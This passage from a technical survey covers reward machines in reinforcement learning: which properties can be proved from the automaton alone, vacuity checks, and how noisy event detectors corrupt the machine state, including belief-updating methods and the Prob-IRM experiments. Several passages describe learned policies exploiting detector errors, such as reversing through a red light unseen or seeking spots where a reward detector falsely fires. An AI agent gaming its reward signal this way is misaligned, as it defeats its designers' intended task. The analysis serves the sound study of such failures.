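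The formal cost is plain in their definition of the product process, whose state contains the full trajectory so far. The agent observes only the ordinary environment step, so it faces the same mismatch as with a counter hidden in a detector. Zhou and Li also note that their machines keep the useful properties of symbolic transducers, including decidability, only "under stricter conditions". (Symbolic transducers are automata whose guards are formulas and whose outputs are functions of the input.)

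Krug and Neider, whose own machines let guards test only the current environment state, conclude that with suitable reward functions, Zhou and Li "do not need the SRM" (symbolic reward machine). A machine with one state, a guard that is always true, and a reward function of the whole history can produce any history-dependent reward. Krug and Neider object to the needless complexity, but the point matters at least as much for verification. It also applies to ordinary reward machines whose detectors have memory, because such a detector is effectively a trajectory predicate.

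### What would enforce the convention?

People don't usually write reward machines with one state and all the task logic in the labeling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues put the order of events in the machine and keep the detectors simple. The formalism doesn't require this division, but it has practical benefits. A one-state machine has no other states from which to generate counterfactual experiences. Reward shaping based on the machine is useless too, because its only state has a single value, which can't reflect progress. Simple detectors are also easier to reuse, since a proposition like "coffee" can serve many tasks, while "success" is specific to one.

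This reply is right about the extreme case but weaker for the small shortcuts that programmers actually take, because the incentives protect only the structure that helps learning. For example, an `in_drawer` detector that also checks whether the drawer is closed doesn't slow learning, but it hides a condition from anyone reading the guard. Krug and Neider observe that a labeling function has to be generic enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, so users either keep extending it or try to anticipate every task from the start. With each extension, part of the task may end up in a detector.

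Software could enforce the one-step rule fairly well. The wrapper could pass L only a copy of (s, a, s′). Python functions can still use global variables, so a test could record a few thousand steps, run L on them again in shuffled order, and compare the labels. Any difference would prove that L depends on something besides the step, but the test could miss some dependencies, such as a counter that affects the labels only after the ten-thousandth call.

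Even a perfect check of this kind would accept that `in_drawer` detector and the one-state construction for Markovian rewards, because neither uses memory. A rule that excluded them would have to limit what a single detector may compute. A weaker rule could require the propositions for an environment to be fixed before anyone writes a task, which would make "success" look out of place next to "coffee" and "office". But `in_drawer` would probably not look out of place, and a reviewer would have to read its code to learn that the drawer must be closed.

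## What can be proved about the automaton without knowing what the labels mean?

An analyst who hasn't read any detector code can treat each proposition as an uninterpreted symbol that may be true or false at any step. Every sequence of labels is then a possible input, and the reward machine is a function from label sequences to rewards, as in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023). Because the machine has finitely many states, algorithms can answer many questions about this function exactly.

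### Checks on guards and states

A machine defines such a function only if its guards are deterministic and complete. In each machine state, no label may satisfy two guards, and every label must satisfy one. In state u₀ of the coffee machine, 128 of the 256 labels contain a decoration, 64 contain coffee but no decoration, and 64 contain neither. The three groups don't overlap and they add up to 256, so u₀ passes. (Its guards mention only two propositions, so a tool has to try only four combinations.)

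The task of delivering both coffee and mail is easier to get wrong. The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues describe for it has one transition out of the initial state for coffee and another for mail, but none for picking up both at once. If the guards are just "coffee" and "mail", the 64 labels that contain both satisfy two guards, so the next state is undefined.

Many machines have an "otherwise" row for all remaining labels. This row makes any machine complete, but it also hides forgotten cases. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the guard "coffee and not office and not decoration" for the coffee task. With that guard, the label {coffee, office} needs its own row. If the designer forgets it, a completeness check reports the gap, whereas an "otherwise" row would keep the machine in its initial state without warning. *ARM-FM* instructs the language model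 that reviews candidate machines both to look for missing cases and to collapse all zero-reward events into an "else" transition.

Two reward machines are equivalent if they give the same rewards on every label trace. A program can check this by feeding both machines the same labels and exploring every pair of states they can reach together. Two four-state machines have at most 16 pairs. For the 2018 coffee machine and the later one, the search returns the two-label counterexample {coffee}, {office, decoration}. Xu and colleagues translate each reward machine into an ordinary finite automaton with one extra state, and a textbook theorem limits the length of the shortest counterexample. For two four-state machines, the limit is nine labels.

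The same comparison inside one machine finds states that a designer can merge. In the coffee machine, these would include "delivered" and "failed", since both give 0 forever. Merging them would leave every reward the same, but a reader could no longer tell success from failure. The definition that Parac and colleagues use avoids this by naming one accepting and one rejecting state. A plain graph search finds states that no label trace can reach, for example because a guard contradicts itself.

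A designer may also want to check the machine against a requirement in temporal logic, such as "the machine gives a reward only if coffee occurs and the office occurs later", where the condition is F (coffee ∧ X F office). The automaton for this formula has three states: waiting for coffee, waiting for the office, and satisfied. Running it alongside the coffee machine gives twelve possible pairs of states, six of them reachable. "Delivered" appears in only one reachable pair, with "satisfied", so the requirement holds. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, describe ordinary model checking as the same kind of containment test, with most of the computation due to the size of the system, which here has only four states.

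### How much reward can a label trace earn?

The machine-state values that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for reward shaping satisfy this equation:

v(u) = max over labels σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

Each value v(u) is also an upper bound on the return from u, because it is the best return over all series of choices of σ, and any label trace is one such series. For γ = 0.9, v(u₀) is 0.9, so no robot can get a discounted return above 0.9 from the coffee reward machine, whatever the building or the detectors. The four-move delivery in the gridworld earns 0.9³ = 0.729. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower bound, which here is 0. If rewards can be negative, the return of an episode cut short by a time limit can exceed the upper bound, so the calculation has to include the time limit.

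The method needs numbers on the transitions. When a machine state outputs a reward function instead, an analyst must also know something about that function. For the running robot that earns 1000 at point F, the only other term is a penalty, which is never positive, so the total is at most 1000. A lower bound would require a limit on the forces the robot can apply.

For a task that never ends, the useful bound is on the average reward per step. A long run through a finite machine consists of cycles plus a leftover path that repeats no state. The long-run average therefore can't exceed the largest average reward around any cycle, which standard graph algorithms can compute. Another task for the running robot gives a reward of 1000 for each lap between points A and B. If the machine has one state for each direction, a lap takes at least two steps, so the robot can't average more than 500 per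 step, apart from the penalty. The bound allows 500 laps in a 1000-step episode, but the best method that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested completed about nine. The bound is correct but of little use for predicting what the robot can do, because the machine doesn't include the distance between A and B.

Cycles can also reveal a badly designed reward. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each pickup to the coffee reward machine, along with a new proposition "spilled" that sends the machine from u₁ back to u₀. The label sequence {coffee}, {spilled}, repeated forever, then earns 0.1 every two steps. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.0, while fetching and delivering coffee earns at most 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09. With γ = 0.9, the cycle earns only about 0.53, and delivery earns at most 1.0. The analyst can find all of this in the automaton, but whether a robot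 could spill and refill that quickly depends on the building and the detectors.

Reward shaping gives a less artificial example. With the values above, the shaped coffee machine gives a reward of 0.09 for every idle step in u₀ and 0.1 for every idle step in u₁. It also gives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out. A check that a decoration label never earns a reward would pass on the original machine and fail on the shaped one. The shaping is nevertheless harmless in theory, because it adds the same 0.9 to every return from u₀. The shaped return is 0.9 for breaking a decoration at once, 0.9 for idling forever, and 1.8 for a two-label delivery.

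### Why "every trace" carries over and "some trace" does not

These results are all about the set of all label traces, but an actual environment produces only some of them. Whether a result carries over to that environment depends on whether it is a claim about every trace or about some trace.

1. At each step, L returns a subset of P, because that is its output type. Every label trace in every environment is therefore a sequence over 2ᴾ.
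2. The realizable label traces, those that some behavior in the environment can produce, form a subset of all sequences over 2ᴾ.
3. The machine is deterministic, so its states and rewards depend only on the label trace.
4. If a property holds for every sequence, it holds for every sequence in the subset. If it holds for some sequence, all its examples may lie outside the subset.

These steps don't require L to be correct. It can have hidden memory, use random numbers or run a badly trained neural network. But it has to return a label, and the label can contain only propositions from the machine's defined set. A detector that never finishes or raises an error produces no label.

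The check over all traces is also as strong as a check can be without information about L. An environment where the agent's actions are the 256 labels and L returns the action taken can produce any label trace. So if a property fails on even one label trace, it fails for some environment and labeling function.

For every labeling function L, the office machine pays no reward from the moment a label contains a decoration. In u₀ and u₁, any such label leads to "failed" and pays 0. In "failed" and "delivered", the episode is over and every later reward is 0. These are the only states, so the claim holds for every trace.

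"A reward of 1 can be earned" also holds for the automaton, as the trace {coffee}, {office} shows, but it can fail in the environment. If someone puts a vase on the office tile, L returns {office, decoration} there. No realizable label then satisfies "office and not decoration", so the robot can never earn anything, even though the automaton hasn't changed. A wall around the office or an office detector that never fires would have the same effect. The 2018 machine would still give a reward of 1 on the tile with the vase, but for a label that contains a decoration.

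Some claims combine both kinds. "Whenever the robot has coffee, it can still complete the delivery" is about every trace that leads to u₁, but it also asserts that each of these traces has a continuation that completes the delivery, and the vase makes that false. Upper bounds on reward carry over because they are claims about every trace, but claims that a policy can achieve a certain reward don't.

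Equivalent machines give the same rewards in every environment, so they also have the same optimal policies. Machines that differ on some trace may still be interchangeable in an environment where that trace never occurs. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the car at intersections, their algorithm inferred a reward machine that differed from the one they had drawn, but the two agreed on every label trace the car could produce.

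### Nine labels out of 256

In the office gridworld, each cell has at most one mark, so only nine of the 256 labels can occur. This reduces the number of possible four-label traces from about 4.3 billion to 6,561.

It also changes the results:

| Question | All 256 labels | The nine realizable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Are the 2018 and later coffee machines equivalent? | No | Yes |
| Are "coffee" and "mail" deterministic guards for the first pickup? | No | Yes |
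| What is the highest discounted return for coffee and mail, if the machine accepts both at once? | 0.9 | 0.81 |

In the last row, a machine with an extra transition for {coffee, mail} could finish in two steps if all 256 labels are possible, but it needs three if each location has only one mark. In each row, the analysis over all labels is correct for that set, but it reports a problem or allows a reward that the gridworld rules out.

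The map rules out further traces. For example, if no coffee cell is next to the office, {coffee} can't be followed immediately by {office}. Xu and colleagues show how to build an automaton that accepts exactly the realizable label traces. They treat the environment as a graph, keep only the transitions with positive probability, and label each one L(s, a, s′). An analyst can then check the reward machine on those traces alone. Even a claim that some trace earns a reward is then reliable, meaning that some behavior produces the trace with positive probability.

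This gain depends on L not changing. If someone puts a vase on the office tile, the two coffee machines are no longer interchangeable, and nothing in the earlier equivalence result indicates this. A program could check at each step that the label has at most one element, which would turn the assumption into an explicit condition on what the detectors pass to the reward machine.

### Properties that hold because nothing happened

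A proof can also hold in every environment and still be useless in one of them. For example, if the request detector never fires, every realizable trace satisfies the requirement "every request is followed by a response", or G (request → F response), even if the robot never responds to anyone. Verification engineers call this vacuous satisfaction.

The usual definition of vacuity replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy. Replacing the response with "false" turns the requirement into G ¬request, "there is never a request". If the system also satisfies this stronger formula, the response played no role in the original result. Ball and Kupferman quote Beer and colleagues as finding that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification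 or the environment. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, applies the same test to those properties.

Some vacuity can be detected from the formula alone. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Their example says that the system will eventually grant access whenever it is busy and whenever it isn't, so "busy" makes no difference. They prove that a formula is inherently vacuous exactly when it is equivalent to requiring that it hold no matter what replaces one particular part of it. Deciding this takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula and needs no information about L.

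The request formula passes that check. It becomes vacuous only on a system where requests never happen, as *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) explains for a similar formula. Detecting this requires knowing which labels can occur, and no algorithm can determine that for all detector code.

Even with that knowledge, the outcome depends on how the designer phrased the requirement. Suppose the decoration detector never fires. The requirement "after a decoration label there is no reward" is then vacuous, and a vacuity check reports it. The requirement G ¬decoration, "there is never a decoration label", isn't vacuous by the standard definition. Replacing "decoration" with "true" makes the formula false, so the requirement passes the check, even though a detector that never fires always satisfies it. Vacuity checks can therefore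 miss a dead detector, which is the fault that a designer of a safety requirement should worry about.

Counting how often each row of the machine fires during training is a check that takes less work. Ball and Kupferman define a similar test for monitors, which are automata that watch a running system. If a set of test runs would also pass with one of the monitor's transitions removed, the pass is vacuous. They distinguish two explanations: the behavior can't occur, or there were too few tests. If the row "decoration → failed" has not fired in a million steps, the robot may have learned to be careful early on, or the detector may be broken. Driving the robot onto a decoration on purpose would show whether the detector works.

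Few such tools exist for hand-written code. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines agent harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and decides when its work is complete. Programmers often write these decisions as commands or test suites. The paper notes that vacuity checks are largely automatic for temporal formulas, but that no equivalent exists for these commands and test suites. Much the same is true of event detectors written in Python.

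### Reported decorations and broken ones

"No reward from a decoration label onward" is true for every L, including one that always returns the empty set for decorations. With that L, the robot can break every vase in the building, deliver the coffee and earn a reward of 1. The proof remains valid because it is about the proposition "decoration" in the label, not about vases.

To extend the conclusion to vases, an analyst must also assume that L outputs "decoration" at every step where the robot breaks a vase. False alarms don't matter for this claim, since they can only deprive the robot of a reward. The claim "the robot earns 1 only if it has fetched and delivered coffee" instead requires that the coffee and office detectors never fire without cause. Missed events cannot make this claim false. A designer can tell from each requirement which kind of error it tolerates, but the automaton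 contains no evidence about how often either kind occurs.

### What checking the product process requires

The product process contains both the machine and the environment, so analyzing it can answer the questions that can't be answered from the automaton alone. This analysis requires knowing the labeling function L and the transitions.

The labeling function L can be known even if nobody understands its code. Xu and colleagues use an office grid where the robot moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slips to each of two adjacent cells with probability 0.05. With 108 positions, four actions and at most three outcomes per action, there are at most 1,296 steps to label. An analyst can call L on all of them and store the results in a table. If L depends only on the step, the table replaces the code completely. A model checker then searches the 432 pairs of position and machine state.

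The search needs only the possible transitions to determine whether the robot can earn a reward of 1. It also needs their numerical probabilities to find the highest probability of a delivery or the expected return. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is not given these probabilities. A physics simulator typically provides samples of what happens next, not a list of all outcomes, and a cup in a drawer can be in infinitely many positions. Neither the table nor the exhaustive search is available for such environments, so the opaque code becomes an obstacle again.

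### What convergence theorems assume about L

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with counterfactual experiences converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The labeling function L is part of the decision process's definition, so the theorem holds for every fixed L that depends only on the current step, but the optimal policy depends on L. If the coffee detector tests for the wrong cell, the robot will learn the best route to the office through that cell.

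If a programmer corrects the detector halfway through training, the existing estimates describe the old process. Q-learning can recover, since the convergence theorem allows any initial estimates, but the learning rate must still be high enough, and training must visit every state-action pair infinitely often after the correction. The theorem assumes a fixed process, so it doesn't apply if the detector keeps changing, for example because it is a neural network still in training.

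Xu and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof for an agent that has to infer the reward machine while learning the policy. They show that the inferred machine eventually agrees with the true one on all realizable label traces, which is enough for an optimal policy. The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. For 108 positions and a four-state machine, that is about 3.2 × 10³³ steps. In their office experiments, the policies became optimal with episodes of only 1,000 steps.

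The huge number comes from making the automaton of realizable traces deterministic, which can double its size with every environment state. A shorter argument for comparing two machines is to track the position and both machine states together. For two four-state machines, there are 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 such triples. A shortest path to a disagreement never visits a triple twice, so any difference can be exposed within 1,728 steps. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also removes cycles from joint paths in a related proof. Both bounds depend on a fixed L, because cycles could not be cut out if a label changed between visits.

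Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the machine describes the task well. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) give the example of a machine that requires event a before event b when the opposite order would be faster. The learner finds the best policy for the machine, which isn't the best for the task. They instead generate a machine that accepts every plan for reaching the goal. In their grid, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass, and the machine accepts both.

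The best policy for a reward machine built from a planning model provably reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps, provided that the planning model and the labels are "adequate", meaning that a fastest policy passes through all the labels of some plan in the right order. If the labeling function L has no proposition for collecting grass, the machine can't include the rope bridge, and the guarantee may fail wherever that bridge would be quicker. The theorem assumes adequacy, and an analyst can't verify it from the machine, because the guards don't show that a proposition is missing.

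### Which properties survive

The table uses the coffee task where possible. "Every L" means every labeling function that returns a set of known propositions at each step.

| Status | Property | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for every L | The machine always has exactly one next state | The guards cover all 256 labels without overlap |
| Kept for every L | Two equivalent machines give the same rewards | They agree on every label trace |
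| Kept for every L | There is no reward from a decoration label onward | True in all four machine states |
| Kept for every L | The discounted return is at most 0.9 (γ = 0.9) | Best value over all label traces |
| Kept for every L | The long-run average reward is at most the best cycle average | Every long run consists of cycles and a short remainder |
| Kept under an assumption on L | The 2018 and later coffee machines are interchangeable | No label contains both office and decoration |
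| Kept under an assumption on L | "Every request is followed by a response" is more than vacuously true | The request label occurs in some realizable trace |
| Kept under an assumption on L | There is no reward after the robot breaks a decoration | The detector reports every breakage when it happens |
| Kept under an assumption on L | Q-learning with counterfactual experiences converges to an optimal policy for the machine | L is fixed and depends only on the step; the agent keeps trying every action in every state |
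| Lost without a model of the environment | The robot can earn a reward of 1 | Requires L and the possible transitions |
| Lost without a model of the environment | The robot delivers the coffee with a given probability | Requires L and the transition probabilities |
| Lost whatever L returns | The robot damages nothing other than decorations | No proposition describes other damage |

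## What happens to a correct automaton when its detectors are wrong?

Suppose a detector wrongly fires on 2% of steps, and each error is independent of the others. The probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64% for an episode of 50 steps. Much better detectors have the same problem in longer episodes:

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
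|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

Parac and colleagues allow up to 500 steps per episode in the coffee task. To keep 95% of episodes of that length free of false alarms, a detector can raise a false alarm on only about one step in 10,000.

A single false alarm can affect the rest of the episode because it changes the machine's state. If the coffee detector fires wrongly in u₀, the reward machine moves to u₁, and the robot can earn a reward of 1 by walking into the office without coffee. The automaton is still correct, and everything proved for all label traces still holds, but the machine's state no longer indicates whether the robot has coffee.

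### How long an error lasts

The coffee machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀, so it can't correct a false coffee label. Other errors have other effects:

| Error | Machine state | Effect | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| False coffee | u₀ | Moves to u₁ | None |
| False office | u₀ | None | Not needed |
| False office | u₁ | Episode ends with a reward of 1 | None |
| False decoration | u₀ or u₁ | Episode ends without a reward | None |
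| Missed coffee | u₀ | Stays in u₀ | The robot steps onto the coffee cell again |
| Missed decoration | u₀ or u₁ | Episode continues | A later decoration label |

If a detector misses an event, the robot can often make up for it by repeating the event. A false label is harder to correct, because the machine needs a transition back to its earlier state and a label that triggers it.

Some machines can recover from a detector error. One example is a patrol machine that starts over after each lap of A, B, C and D. If the B detector fires wrongly while the machine is waiting for B, the robot skips B on that lap. On the next lap the machine waits for B again, so the robot misses only one visit.

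A designer can also replace a remembered event with a fact that the detector checks at every step. With the guard "office and holding coffee", only the reading in the office matters. At an error rate of 2%, a robot that makes a single visit without coffee has a 2% chance of earning the reward. With the original machine, a robot that arrives without coffee after 50 steps has a 64% chance. The advantage shrinks if the robot can stay in the office, since the chance of at least one false reading reaches 51% after 35 steps there.

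According to Parac and colleagues, Nodari found in 2023 that wrong labels significantly degrade the performance of agents that use reward machines, because the agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong objectives.

### A machine state that the agent can't see

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) studies agents that have to act without correct labels, and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) extends this work. In their setting, a true labeling function determines the reward, but the agent can't call it. Instead, the agent has a model, such as a sensor or a neural network, that estimates labels from everything observed so far. The agent receives the true rewards during training, but afterward it has to rely on the estimated labels.

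When the detectors can be wrong, the current machine state is a hidden part of the environment. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is then equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the full state. The hidden state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩ from the product process, and the agent sees only its ordinary observations.

They also prove that the choice of estimation model doesn't change the best achievable behavior. The model computes its estimates from observations the agent already has, so an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could behave just as well without it. A good model only makes the policy easier to learn.

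Hiding the true labels makes no difference to the best behavior if the agent can see the full environment state, because the labels are then a function of what it has seen. If the agent can't see the full state, hiding the labels can make a large difference. In one counterexample, the environment is permanently in one of two states that look identical, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. A proposition is true in only one of the states, so an agent that sees the labels knows the right action from the second step on, while one that doesn't can only guess.

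### Why thresholding fails

The simplest way to handle an uncertain detector is thresholding. The agent treats a proposition as true if its estimated probability is at least 50%, passes the resulting label to the machine, and assumes the machine's new state is correct. This discards the uncertainty, and an error at one step carries over into later machine states.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of a grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two apart, but it has an estimated probability of gold for each cell. For one pyrite cell, that estimate is 60%. Thresholding rounds this up to a yes, so digging there moves the estimated machine state to "has gold" with complete certainty. The rounded detector is correct about every other cell.

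Thresholding can fail even with the best possible estimate when the agent can't see everything. In another of their environments, a car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the traffic light when it reverses through an intersection. If the light is red less than half the time, the most accurate guess about whether a reversing car ran a red light is always no, so thresholding never registers a violation. Li and colleagues warned in 2022 that a policy "might abuse this" by reversing through the intersection instead of waiting for green.

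### One belief update by hand

An alternative is to keep a probability for each machine state. Li and colleagues call the standard way of doing this independent belief updating. Let b(u) be the current machine-state belief and P(σ) the estimated probability of label σ at this step. The new belief is

b′(u) = Σ b(u′) · P(σ), summed over all pairs (u′, σ) with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.

In words, each machine state passes its probability on to its successors, in proportion to how likely the labels are that lead there.

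The coffee machine without decorations has three states: u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (coffee fetched) and delivered. Suppose the belief is 0.7 for u₀, 0.3 for u₁ and 0 for delivered. At the next step, the detectors estimate a probability of 0.2 for coffee and 0.6 for the office. Only coffee affects the transition from u₀, and only the office affects the transition from u₁.

| New state | From u₀ | From u₁ | From delivered | New belief |
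|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| u₁ | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0 | 0.26 |
| delivered | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The new beliefs add up to 1, and the expected reward for the step is 0.18. Thresholding would have started from the most likely state, u₀, rounded coffee down to false and the office up to true, and stayed in u₀ as if a delivery were impossible.

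The expected rewards computed this way are averages over label traces. An upper bound that holds for every label trace, such as the 0.9 bound for the coffee machine, also holds for these averages, however bad the estimates are.

### When a second look adds nothing

Now suppose the robot stands still for another step and the detectors give the same estimates. The same calculation raises the belief in "delivered" from 0.18 to 0.336. But if each cell has at most one mark, as in the office gridworld, and the marks don't move, the correct probability is still 0.18, because a robot that had no coffee when it stepped on the cell can't complete a delivery there by waiting.

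The update goes wrong because it treats each estimate as an independent chance for the event to occur. In an example from Li and colleagues, the mining robot believes that a cell contains gold with probability 0.3. After one dig there, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. After two digs it is 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which passes 0.9 at the seventh dig. But either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the belief should stay at 0.3.

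Parac and colleagues work through a similar case in the office. The robot moves onto a coffee cell and stays there for two more steps, and the coffee sensor fires each time. The belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

The correct belief depends on the source of the errors. If the sensor always makes the same mistake in the same cell, the second and third readings add no information, and the belief should stay at 0.65. If errors are independent across readings, three detections in a row are strong evidence. The sensor detects coffee with probability 0.99 and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so Bayes' rule would give a probability above 0.999. One detection followed by two readings without coffee should reduce the probability to about 0.0002, but the belief update would leave it at 0.65 because the machine has no transition from u₁ to u₀.

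Li and colleagues use the same asymmetry to prove that independent updating can fail whatever estimates it uses. In their proof, a hidden coin flip determines whether a proposition is true throughout the episode, and the machine moves permanently from one state to another if it is. The first observation reveals nothing, so the correct belief gives each state a probability of one half. If the second observation reveals that the proposition is false, the correct probability of the second state drops to 0. Independent updating can't lower that probability below one half because no transition leads out of the second state.

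Independence is a reasonable assumption when the detector evaluates something new at each step. Digs in four different cells are four separate chances of finding gold, unless a shared cause such as bad lighting affects all four estimates. In a small grid, a programmer can therefore update the belief only on the first dig in each cell. This doesn't work for camera images or continuous positions, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice but often sees nearly the same thing.

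For such environments, Li and colleagues propose temporal dependency modelling, in which a recurrent neural network reads the whole history and predicts the machine state directly. The network can learn that a second look at the same cell adds no information. It can also retract an earlier conclusion, which independent updating can't do if the machine has no path back to an earlier state.

The drawback is that the network replaces part of the automaton. Its training data must include the true machine states, and it works for only one machine, so a new task needs a new network even if all its propositions are old. An analyst also can't rely on the network to respect the machine's transitions. With the hand-computed belief, the probability of "failed" never decreases, because the machine has no transition out of that state. The network could output at one step that the robot has broken a decoration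 and at the next that the robot is still waiting for coffee, which the automaton rules out.

### Four environments and three ways of tracking the state

Li and colleagues compared the three methods in the mining grid and in three harder environments. In the grid, the robot loses 0.02 in reward for every move, which favors short routes, and it trains for a million steps. In the other environments, the agents receive image or sensor observations and use neural networks. To train the estimators, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes per environment from an agent acting at random and labeled them with the true propositions and machine states. They averaged the learning curves over eight runs.

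In the traffic light environment, the car collects a package and brings it home. It earns 1 for each stage and receives a penalty at home if it ran a red light. In the kitchen environment, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Opening the door and doing a chore each reduce the reward by 0.05. In the color matching environment, a simulated robot car reads the name of a color, touches the pillar of that color and drives to a portal. The colors come from a set of 18 and change every episode.

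| Environment | Thresholding | Independent belief updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Digs up nearby pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | Stays outside | Enters and finishes the chores |
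| Color matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

The kitchen result follows from the same arithmetic as the mining example. Outside the kitchen, the best estimate of the probability that a given chore is done is 1/3 at every step. Treating each step as independent gives a belief of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps, the belief is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three together, while the true probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, or about 4%. An agent that believes the chores are done has no reason to accept the penalty for opening the door.

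Thresholding does well here almost by accident. It rounds a probability of 1/3 down to "not done", which is wrong a third of the time but sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. The reverse happens in the traffic light example, so neither simple method is safer in general.

Temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. A recurrent policy that ignored the reward machine made little progress in any environment, so a machine with uncertain labels was much more useful than no machine. Temporal dependency modelling also predicted the true machine state most accurately in all four environments, on 100 test episodes from a random policy.

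These results depend on having true training labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some transitions may occur too rarely to provide enough data. These likely include the transitions for accidents and violations, which are often the reason for having the machine.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM handles noisy labels while learning both the reward machine and the policy. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* introduced it in 2024 for small grids, with Q-values stored in a table. In 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, so the method also works with continuous states.

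Parac and colleagues define their noise levels by the percentage of a sensor's detections that are correct, so the sensors are better than those levels suggest. Only two of the 108 office cells have coffee. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, a sensor with 99% sensitivity (the share of real events it detects) and 99% specificity (the share of non-events for which it reports nothing) would detect coffee correctly 198 times and raise 106 false alarms, so only 65% of its detections would be right. For two coffee cells, the 80% level requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. Even that sensor has a 90% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps.

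Prob-IRM learns a machine as follows:

1. It records the probability of each proposition at each step of an episode, along with whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither.
2. It draws ten ordinary label traces from these probabilities. A proposition with probability 0.8 appears at that step in about eight of them.
3. It passes the traces to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties for traces that the machine classifies wrongly. Frequent traces have higher penalties, so ILASP can ignore rare ones that probably contain errors.
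4. While training a policy, it tracks a machine-state belief with independent updating. If the belief at the end of episodes disagrees too much with the actual outcomes, it learns a new machine and restarts the policy.

In the 2026 experiments with noise in one or two sensors, Prob-IRM performed about as well at all noise levels as agents with a correct handwritten machine on the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task. On the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, it succeeded reliably at the 90% level but did worse at 80%, because of one particularly difficult set of maps. It also solved three tasks with moving colored balls. An earlier method that treats the sensor readings as correct did well on the office tasks without noise, but much worse with it.

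With sensors at the 80% level, agents learned sequences of up to three locations well, began to struggle with four, and did very badly with five. Longer tasks leave ILASP fewer clean examples to learn from. The probability that a sampled trace contains all the true events is 0.8³, or about 51%, for three locations and 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for five, even before counting false events.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* also tested noise in all the sensors that the coffee task uses. When only half of the detections were right, the experiments didn't finish within 24 hours. The paper describes 75% as a soft limit for reliable use, since training time rises quickly when fewer detections than that are right.

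In the 2026 version of this test, Prob-IRM did better than the agents with the correct machine, because one of that machine's transitions made it less robust to sensor noise. The transition goes from u₀ directly to success on a label with both coffee and the office. The gridworld never produces that label, so the transition is harmless with perfect detectors, but two noisy sensors give the label a small probability at every step. The belief in success therefore accumulates, and because the training program ends an episode when the belief in a terminal state reaches one half, episodes could end before the robot had done anything. The machine Prob-IRM learned accumulated this probability more slowly.

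Both versions also compare belief updating with thresholding at the 80% level. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 made learning impossible because no detection ever reached it. The 2024 paper says the lower threshold worked because it identifies every proposition correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the sensor model, in which one detection in five is false and still passes the threshold. The result does show how sensitive thresholding is to a number the designer may not know.

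For verification, learning the machine adds another step that can go wrong. An analyst can check a learned machine the same way as a handwritten one, but the learned machine is only the best compromise between keeping the rules short and fitting noisy examples. Parac and colleagues describe a building where the robot can reach the office only by passing through the coffee location. Prob-IRM would learn a machine that rewards the robot just for reaching the office, which agrees with every trace from that building. If someone then opens a second door to the office, the machine will reward a robot that arrives without coffee.

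### Errors that a policy can seek out

The calculations so far treat detector errors as chance events. But if a learner gets its reward from the detectors, that reward depends on the label traces rather than on what happens in the building. Once the learner finds places where a reward detector fires wrongly, it will therefore tend to go there.

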